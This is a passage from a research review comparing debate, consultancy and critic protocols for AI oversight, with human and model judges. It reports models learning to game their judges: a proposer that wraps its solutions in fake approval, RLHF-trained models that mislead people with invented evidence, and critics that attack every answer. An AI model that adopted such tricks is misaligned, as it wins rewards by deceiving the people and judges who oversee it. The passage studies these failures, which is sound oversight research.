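With simpler instructions, the gap shrank because consultancy scores rose while debate scores hardly changed. About half of the original 14 points therefore came from the original instructions, which had lowered the smaller judge's scores when it heard only one side. The researchers had suspected those instructions after finding that the judge sometimes invented bugs in working programs. In one case it described a corrupted list even though the line above contained the check that prevented it. They treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. The simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss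 judge's scores under every protocol, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. The researchers ran the puzzle pairings only with the original instructions, so the larger gains there may be inflated too.

An independent critic adds little when the judge is as capable as the critic. Oversight is meant for weaker judges, which have more to gain, but a judge can also be too weak to use the help. The judge needs to be able to test a specific objection once someone has raised it, even if it can't solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles by itself and still checked the critic's claims in nearly every verdict the reviewers examined.

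### Tasks where objections are harder to test

Code and grid puzzles suit this procedure because one failing input or one wrong cell can refute an answer. Even mathematics caused trouble in the pilot debates that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, because models reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps. A critic could refute a step without refuting the answer, and the judge ruled only on the answer. The researchers collected recent olympiad problems to see whether the models had memorised the answers, and the same thing happened. They now plan to grade each part of a solution separately.

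They also recommend testing the critic and judge before relying on them, by labelling a small sample of real tasks, comparing their scores and reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections. In research planning or experimental design, someone would first have to produce trustworthy labels. A critic might still help by pointing out a hidden assumption in an experiment, but a judge can't test that assumption as easily as it can step through a program. The study didn't train any models on the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the critic's advantage would last once models learned what the judge rewards.

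### The earlier negative results

Three months before the May paper, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from a similar setup. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B, on programming tasks and an earlier version of the grid puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Judges that saw only the answers usually did at least as well as those that also read arguments.

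Debate beat consultancy only once, on the puzzles, when the GPT-5 debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the highest-scoring one. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Khan and colleagues found a similar result with more persuasive debaters on the story questions.

Elasky and Nakasako's worst result came when two proposers each wrote a program and then debated. The judge accepted 90% of wrong programs, compared with 39% when the two proposers acted as separate consultants and 30% when the judge saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that a judge watching two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one must be right.

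By May they had a different explanation. Many of the programming tasks had ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the original collection. A program could follow the written instructions and still fail the tests, so a judge that accepted it after a careful debate would be marked wrong. Faulty tests may well account for much of the 90%, but they can't explain why debate also trailed consultancy on the puzzles when debaters wrote only one version of each speech, since a grid either matches the key or doesn't. The later findings suggest that GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B may also have been too weak to check what they read. Qwen3-4B was also the judge in one of the two pairings that gained nothing in May.

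### Fully open debate

A free critic still responds to an answer that someone else has chosen. Kenton and colleagues (2024) proposed an untested version, fully open debate, in which both debaters would choose their own answers and could agree. Such agreement would naturally lead to a draw. In preliminary tests in their later training study, debates that allowed draws did no better than training a lone model.

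How much a judge could learn from fully open debate depends on whether the debaters make the same mistakes. Suppose each picks the right one of two answers 88% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 21% of questions and both be wrong on only 1.4%. Agreement would then be strong evidence that their answer was right, and the judge could look closely at the questions where they disagreed, with each side arguing for an answer it had chosen. If they always made the same mistakes, they would both be wrong on 12% of questions and never disagree, so the debate would in effect be an open consultancy with two speakers.

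The Opus critic endorsed many wrong answers from another copy of Opus, so two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. Using different models, or wording the question differently for each debater, might produce more disagreement. If one side must always object, the judge will hear a case against the shared mistakes, but also against every right answer.

The February debates between two proposers are the closest test of fully open debate, because both models chose freely and the judge could accept both answers or neither. When a question has two options and one correct answer, a disagreement guarantees that one side is right, but two different programs can both be wrong. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how fully open debate would perform on the two-option questions that Kenton and colleagues used.

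## Whether free choice resembles real use

One argument for open protocols is that they match how people use AI models. An assistant gives the answer it favours, that answer is usually right, and the user knows this from experience. Assigned consultancy has none of these features. The debate researcher who defended assigning answers by coin flip in a reply to *Open consultancy* agreed that the comparison becomes more realistic once models choose their answers. Recchia and colleagues add that a coin-flip design can't show what happens when a judge knows a model is generally right.

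The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues only partly resembled real use, because the judges didn't know that the consultant had chosen its answer or how often the consultant was right. How much realism free choice adds also depends on the judge's role.

### Advising, labelling and checking

Most users want a correct answer and have one model's advice to go on. The right measure for them is how often they end up with a correct answer when the model is right as often as it is in real use. Accepting its answer without reading the argument can be sensible if a mistake would do little harm. Open consultancy fits this situation well because the model chooses which answer to defend. If a coin flip decided that instead, the results would be a poor guide to how often these users will end up with a wrong answer.

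When a judge labels answers for training, the model still writes its own answers, so free choice is again realistic. Elasky and colleagues evaluated debate mainly for this purpose, rather than to help people answer questions. Deference is useless here because rewarding every answer equally teaches the model nothing, even if 90% of the labels are correct. Developers also learn little from problems the model always solves, so the share of correct answers is probably well below that in everyday use on the problems that are useful for training. A good test of labelling therefore needs both the model's own mistakes, which an open protocol provides, and a score that gives deference no credit, which the coin flip provides. Elasky and colleagues come close by pairing a free proposer with macro-F1.

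A third use is checking a model that nobody yet has reason to trust. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. The model chooses what to claim, as in an open protocol, but its record on medical or legal questions is weak evidence about this claim, and nobody can look up how often such claims are true. Telling judges in an experiment that the model is usually right would give them a reason to trust it that the real checker lacks. Even odds of a correct answer aren't realistic either, but they stop the judge from relying on the model's record.

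### Chatting with a fallible assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment at Anthropic that was close to open consultancy. People answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from many subjects, and the other answered questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Nobody told the assistant to defend an answer. Participants could question it however they liked and reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again.

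| Task | People alone | Assistant alone | Assistant alone, best prompting | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Stories with a time limit | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

People working with the assistant did better than either did alone, but each figure for people comes from only four participants. The researchers dropped a fifth participant from each group, who had scored 84% or 89% without help, better than the assistant. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the assistant. Someone overseeing a model on questions without known answers wouldn't have that feedback.

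Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people asked the assistant nothing. People who reset the conversation at least once did worse, although Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended resetting as a way to cross-examine the assistant. The same patterns appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

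A rough calculation shows how much of the gain this strategy could explain. Suppose someone knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. That person would score 57% alone. If an assistant that is right 57% of the time answered every question the person didn't know, the pair would score between 75% and 76%. This is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed, and the pair could reach it without anyone evaluating an argument. The calculation favors the strategy, because it assumes that the assistant is as accurate on the questions people don't know as on the ones they do.

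The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the two can occur together without one causing the other. The strategy also can't explain the results on the stories. Participants didn't have time to learn those answers for themselves, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Many participants asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. The story results are therefore better evidence that people were checking the assistant, though on a task where a quotation can show whether an answer is right.

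Today, people can reasonably use an assistant by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. This will become less effective as a method of oversight, because it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't.

### When people can't rely on their own knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would help little. They chose subjects that few people know, namely contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their 192 questions had two options each, and GPT-3.5 had answered 75% of them correctly when asked directly. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, got three questions that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the assistant was right most of the time, but not always.

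Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model, and then gave new probabilities. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read two arguments that GPT-3.5 had written, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate.

Participants' accuracy was 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. Always accepting the model's direct answer would have scored 75%. Participants who hadn't read the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below that 75%. Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from either the 75% or the 69%.

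The model was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them (38%). The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 103 of the model's 576 right answers (18%). Because the model was right three times out of four, they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

Even the 38% overstates how well people checked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, or had some other source for the answer. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's mistakes, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them.

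Participants who had read the two arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the others. If the four-point difference between the groups came entirely from the questions the model got wrong, the difference on those questions would be about 16 points. The analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it needs repeating. The result fits the 2024 finding that open debate helps weak judges most when the model has chosen the wrong answer, and extends it to human judges.

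### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes without outside sources is little time to check a legal argument. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and paid $17.50 per question. The questions covered nearly the same subjects as before. Participants gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, before giving a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants again knew only that the answers were right most of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to research when checking its answer.

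Final accuracy was 74% without the suggested questions and 73% with them, so neither group did better than it would have by deferring to GPT-4. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and even more confident after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. One participant found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

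Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. That explanation is plausible, but the rise alone doesn't establish it. Someone who looks for a contradiction and doesn't find one has some reason to be more confident, and participants couldn't know which answers were wrong. Their confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something. A firmer conclusion is that 20 minutes of research usually didn't lead motivated non-experts to doubt the wrong answers they had trusted.

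Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. People who saw GPT-4's answers without the suggested questions scored around 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 12 for the ten. One would expect this narrower spread if most people accepted most of GPT-4's answers. The ten weren't randomly assigned, and there were too few of them to show that seeing an answer first holds good researchers back, but their results are a good reason to test it.

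Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Their own methods were simple, and they warn against reading their results as evidence against longer debates.

### What the coin flip removes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in settings such as aviation, it leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice. Labellers are susceptible too. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports and checked values that had been filled in for them, some of which were wrong. According to the safety report, people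 were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

When a coin flip decides which answer the model defends, judges have no good reason to trust the model, though they may still be biased about the subject. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who started out less confident in their own view benefited more from debate. People who have learned to trust a model may similarly benefit less from a debate about its answer, but an experiment with even odds can't show this because its judges have had no chance to learn that trust.

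In open debate, the experimenter could avoid saying which debater is the protagonist, but a judge who can guess which answer the model prefers may still lean towards it. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. They suggest testing whether oversight methods still work when judges have already seen the model's answer.

Automation bias is part of real use, so an experiment that removes it may make a method look safer than it is. But including it makes the result harder to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) borrows a distinction between sensitivity and response bias from research on people who monitor machines. Sensitivity is how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and response bias is how ready the judge is to accept an answer. The monitoring research found that decision aids can change people's response bias without improving their sensitivity.

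In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, judges accepted 82% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. The standard model of sensitivity assumes that each answer gives the judge a noisy impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the judge accepts any answer above some threshold. Under this model, those rates imply that the average impressions of right and wrong answers differ by only about 0.6 standard deviations. With sensitivity that low and 75% of answers right, the most accurate policy is to accept 98% of right answers and 94% of wrong ones. That policy would score 75.3%, barely more than the 75% from accepting every answer.

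Participants lost accuracy by being too suspicious, given how poorly they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Persuading them to trust the model more would have raised their score by about four points but removed nearly all of their oversight. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would score about 62% if right and wrong answers were equally likely. Coin-flip accuracy therefore mostly reflects sensitivity, while accuracy in an open protocol also depends on whether the judge's threshold for accepting an answer suits the base rate. A user needs both good sensitivity and a suitable threshold. A developer choosing between oversight methods mainly needs to know about sensitivity, because people can adjust their threshold once they know how reliable the model is.

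### Keeping judges attentive

The researcher who replied to Roger worried that, under open protocols, judges might stop paying attention and defer too early once a model became reasonably trustworthy. A judge who reads 100 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time has only about five mistakes to find. Staying careful is hard when it so rarely catches an error, and a judge who starts skimming will seldom notice that the results are any worse.

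The researcher's remedy was to concentrate checking on likely mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had an AI system rate whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The system rated each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of ratings that agreed with the majority. Where confidence was 62% or lower, people rated the sentence instead, without seeing the system's rating.

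| Sentences | Number | AI ratings that were right | AI mistakes, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unsure, so people decided | 280 | 60.5% | 111 |
| AI more confident, so its rating stood | 1,638 | 92% | 125 |

The base rate among the checked sentences fell from 87.7% to 60.5%, close to the 50% of a coin flip. People were right on 71.3% of them, which raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. The odds in a coin-flip experiment are therefore closer to those in this kind of checking than to those in everyday use. But the mistakes people see are the model's own, and judges in the 2024 experiments found such mistakes harder to catch than falsehoods the experimenters had assigned.

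The second row of the table shows the weakness of selecting sentences to check by confidence. More than half of the system's mistakes were in sentences that nobody checked because the system was confident about them. This method finds mistakes that a model is unsure about, but it would not reveal a falsehood that a model deliberately presented with confidence.

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people while they checked. Search results and selected evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, but people relied too heavily on the system when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Open consultancy necessarily shows the judge a verdict and a case for it. As people got better at the task with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, so assistance that works in a single session may not help judges who do the job every day.

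Random checks can catch confident mistakes. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person accepts a model's claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a falsehood. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, checking one requirement at random will reveal the problem 2% of the time. Provided that the organiser checks carefully, that chance doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is, how good its record is or how much the organiser trusts it. However, the organiser would need many such checks to be fairly sure, and many questions can't be divided up in this way.

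## Whether training rewards the model for choosing the truth

In 2024 Roger asked for an experiment that trains a consultant to be convincing, lets it choose its side, and checks whether it drifts towards answers it thinks are wrong. Prompted experiments can't settle this because a prompted model never finds out which answers the judge accepts, so it can't learn to choose wrong answers where they would earn more approval. In the 2024 open consultancies, the consultant's choice was also defined as the answer it would have given anyway.

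Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of several drafts. This applies some pressure to persuade, but it can only select from arguments that an untrained model already writes. Suppose a model uses an effective but misleading style of argument once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 16 drafts has about a 0.16% chance of containing an example, while a training run of 300,000 attempts will contain about 30. Each example that earns a high reward makes the model more likely to argue that way again.

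### A lone proposer and a frozen judge

The experiment closest to Roger's came from Google DeepMind in August 2026, when Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team did not update during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it.

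In the single-player version, a proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Its reward, r, is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the answer. Because the proposer picks its own answer, and that answer is final after training, this is in effect the variant of Roger's open consultancy in which the model reasons before choosing. The main differences are that the proposer can give any answer instead of one of two, and that nobody trained the judge to score each case as if a coin flip had picked the side.

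At first the training worked as Roger would hope, and the model learned to outperform the weaker judge that trained it. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge's own score. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that a lone model learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried.

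The proposer learned to surround its solutions with commentary disguised as someone else's approval. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one late solution, the judge accepted a wrong answer. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many different typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The proposer noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, assumed that letter 9 always came next, and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others.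 If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 has k + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over every possible selection gives 704 orders. The judge made the same assumption when it retraced the argument.

The proposer may well have believed its answer. Kenton and colleagues measured whether final answers were right, not whether the model believed them, so the experiment answers only part of Roger's question. Accuracy could fall because the model knows the right answer but defends another, or because it has stopped solving problems carefully now that quick solutions get as much approval. Both are bad for someone who wants correct answers, but only the first is the drift Roger described. Counting how often the model reaches one answer in its private reasoning and gives another in its solution would help distinguish the two explanations.

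### How the reward stops favouring right answers

In an invented example, suppose the judge starts by accepting 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones (c = 0.9 and w = 0.4 in Roger's terms). A model that learns to solve ten more problems in every hundred raises its average reward by 0.05. Now suppose the model finds a style of presentation that leads the judge to accept 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, adopting the style raises its average reward from 0.75 to 0.97. After that, learning to solve another ten problems in every hundred raises it by only 0.003.

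Accuracy would level off if the model learned only a style that works equally well for every answer. It falls only if training rewards something that makes correct answers less likely. The judge may find a neat but incorrect shortcut more convincing than a long, correct calculation that it struggles to follow, and on those problems w is greater than c.

Such habits also carry over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues compared the rewards models earned on their training problems with those they earned on new ones. The gap was much larger for models trained on the true answers than for models trained on the judge's verdicts, and this difference grew when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. The researchers suggest that a judge makes much the same exploitable errors on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

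Tricks that win approval on almost any question undermine Roger's noisy-judge model, in which the consultant stays honest because it can't predict the judge's errors. When such a trick works, the judge's errors are predictable, and a model can learn the trick without knowing how the judge will react to a particular answer.

### When people judge the answers

The best-known evidence that training can produce the same effect on people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model read a question about a story, chose one of two answers and argued for it, again as in open consultancy. Another model wrote programs. Paying people to score every attempt would have cost too much, so the researchers used automated rewards. For the stories, they trained reward models on human judgements,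 either of arguments about these stories or of general chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

Human judges then evaluated the outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each story question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program.

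| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of story arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. People spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as before and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained story model defended false answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. The reward caused the problem, rather than training itself, because models rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

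Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected faulty programs written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary feedback.

However, the design made it unlikely that training would reward the model for choosing the truth. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 480 before the model read them. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer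 and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so the model could learn only to persuade. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the stories with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before.

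The original result and the rerun fit Roger's condition well. When the judge has no information about the truth, c and w are about equal and training improves only the arguments. When the judge is well informed, training can teach the model to be right. The mathematics experiment also shows that a judge can start out informative and become less so during a single run, as the model learns what the judge overlooks.

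### Training a critic alongside the proposer

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which read the proposer's visible solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, which encouraged it to attack every answer. This setup is a trained version of open debate. One model played both roles under different instructions and learned from both.

| Training | Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
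|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | Frozen judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic | Frozen judge, after reading the critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone | True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The peak was about two points higher, which closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

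Keeping accuracy at its peak matters more than raising the peak by two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when a lone proposer is most accurate. If accuracy stays level after the peak, stopping training late does much less harm.

A difference in training speed weakens the comparison. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for the two-player runs to keep them stable, and half of each batch trained the critic, so the proposer learned more slowly. That alone could delay its discovery of tricks. To check whether the players were still improving, the team pitted each version against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%, after which neither made consistent progress. This suggests that accuracy levelled off because the players had stopped learning, rather than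 because they had barely begun. Training a lone proposer at the lower rate would be a cleaner test.

At their best, the critics did what debate's supporters hope for. One problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer's answer depended on an intermediate value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer.

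### Critics that exploit the judge

The critics also learned to exploit the judge. When the team set no limit on length, critiques grew longer and longer, critics won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong answers almost the same reward, as happened when the judge accepted nearly everything from the lone proposer.

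Word limits of 50, 100 or 150, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training would probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default. The drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Developers would also have to choose a limit for tasks without an answer key. They could see if a critic was winning every round, but they couldn't measure accuracy to detect a milder imbalance.

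The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its attack, while the proposer has to anticipate the attack. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this. After training they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, provided that the answers improve. They compare the ideal critic to a motivated defence attorney who looks for every real weakness in the case. But the critics they trained also relied on emphatic formatting and demands that the judge reject the solution, and an attack that works equally well on every answer gives the proposer no incentive to be right.

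Another team, whose concurrent work Kenton and colleagues discuss, saw this happen while the proposer was still improving. The team trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in a standard competition mathematics dataset and used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Proposers trained against a critic became more accurate than proposers trained alone, but less accurate than those trained on true answers. However, the critics learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the version with a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, the judge began rejecting many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

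The proposer's accuracy can rise in these circumstances because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and later only 20% and 5%. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy drops from 76% to 35%. But a right answer is now four times as likely as a wrong one to be accepted, up from twice as likely, so training still rewards the proposer for being right. Judge accuracy, the usual measure in prompted experiments, can therefore be a poor guide to what training rewards.

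In this experiment the lone proposer's accuracy also rose throughout, which is evidence against the idea that training on a weak judge soon leads a model away from the truth. But the published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also note that the starting model had already nearly mastered its problems, which they think is why the team had to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens. The run may have ended before accuracy began to fall.

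### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To make the judge depend more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. A lone proposer exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did with a critic alone. Preliminary runs showed no benefit from a reply for the ordinary judge.

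This is encouraging for debate as a source of reward, but the debates were poor. Critics facing the weakened judge often misquoted the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and proposers replied with accusations of their own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it read a reply. A person would have learned little from many of these exchanges about why an answer was right.

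### Whether the critic has to learn too

A prompted critic would be simpler than a trained one, but the evidence conflicts on whether it is enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer trained against a frozen critic did no better than one trained alone, or did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. But experiments by Arcadia Alignment suggest that an untrained critic provides most of the benefit.

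Arcadia's team didn't update any models. From their 50 solutions to each problem, usually written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, they calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n at random and kept the one the judge rated highest. If the solutions are ranked from 1 for the lowest rated to N for the highest, the probability of keeping the one with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

Raising n simulates stronger training. With 50 solutions, the highest-rated one has an 18% chance of being selected when n is 10 and a 33% chance when n is 20.

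When the judge rated solutions without a critic, selecting more strongly for highly rated solutions lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on grid puzzles. The team had chosen problems that the proposer usually got wrong, so these results apply to hard questions, not typical ones. The programming result shows that the most convincing answer can be less likely than average to be right, even when the model has not been trained to persuade.

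Adding a critic reduced the harm on programs and formal proofs. The researchers then applied the same kind of selection to the critic, favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating, but this made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's ratings over many critiques helped a lot, while favouring the most damaging critiques helped little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply.

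On programs and puzzles, proposers facing a critic did better than proposers allowed an equivalent amount of extra thinking, so the critic's benefit didn't come only from extra computation. On formal proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate.

The two teams' conclusions may both be right, each for the pressure that team applied. Selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't build a habit that carries over to the next problem, whereas a proposer in training faces the same frozen critic thousands of times and can learn what it misses. Arcadia's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, because they worked out an input that made the program fail, while weaker critics tried to find one and gave up.

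### Training debaters who can't choose

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) studied models that had to defend an assigned answer. It therefore shows how training changes a model's arguments, separately from any effect on which answer the model picks. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the science-fiction questions, as a debater and separately as a consultant, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend as the consultants improved.

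The judge's flat accuracy is more favorable to Roger's argument than it may seem. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and about 50% afterwards, while its accuracy averaged 68% across the run. If a coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right or wrong answer, that accuracy implies that the judge accepted right answers about 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Together, these figures suggest that acceptance rose from about 54% to 68% for right answers and from 18% to 32% for wrong ones. The consultants became more persuasive whichever answer they defended, and right answers kept their advantage on average.

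The judge's training may have helped. Arnesen and colleagues found that an unmodified GPT-4 Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so they trained it on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies until it was better calibrated. Roger similarly advises that a judge score each case as if a coin flip had decided which side the model argued.

But the consultants improved without offering better evidence. By the end they quoted the story 70% less than at the start, a change the researchers call barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in the first. Debaters almost doubled their use of quotations. The researchers also tested both on an untrained GPT-4o judge. Win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Much of what the consultants had learned evidently appealed to one particular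 judge, and with more training such habits might have eroded the advantage of defending the correct answer.

The study is also relevant to Khan's claim that debate works mainly because the judge can compare arguments. The 68% accuracy came from judging one consultant at a time. Averaging the verdicts on two consultants who defended opposite answers raised accuracy to 72%, and showing the judge both cases side by side raised it to 75%. A real debate, in which each side could answer the other, reached 77%, so rebuttal added little here beyond the benefit of comparison.

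Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to a mathematics problem, both from the same proposer, and asked which was better. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one solution. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Unlike two opposing cases about a story, two solutions to the same problem can share a mistake, so comparing them may not reveal it.

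### Which premise fails

*Open consultancy* makes two assumptions in its argument. The first is that training leads a model to defend whatever convinces the judge, and the second is that the true answer usually convinces the judge more. The lone proposer's reward rose, which fits the first assumption. The second held early in the mathematics runs, when accuracy rose above the judge's own and even proposers instructed to answer wrongly moved towards right answers. It weakened as the proposer found arguments whose flaws the frozen judge couldn't detect.

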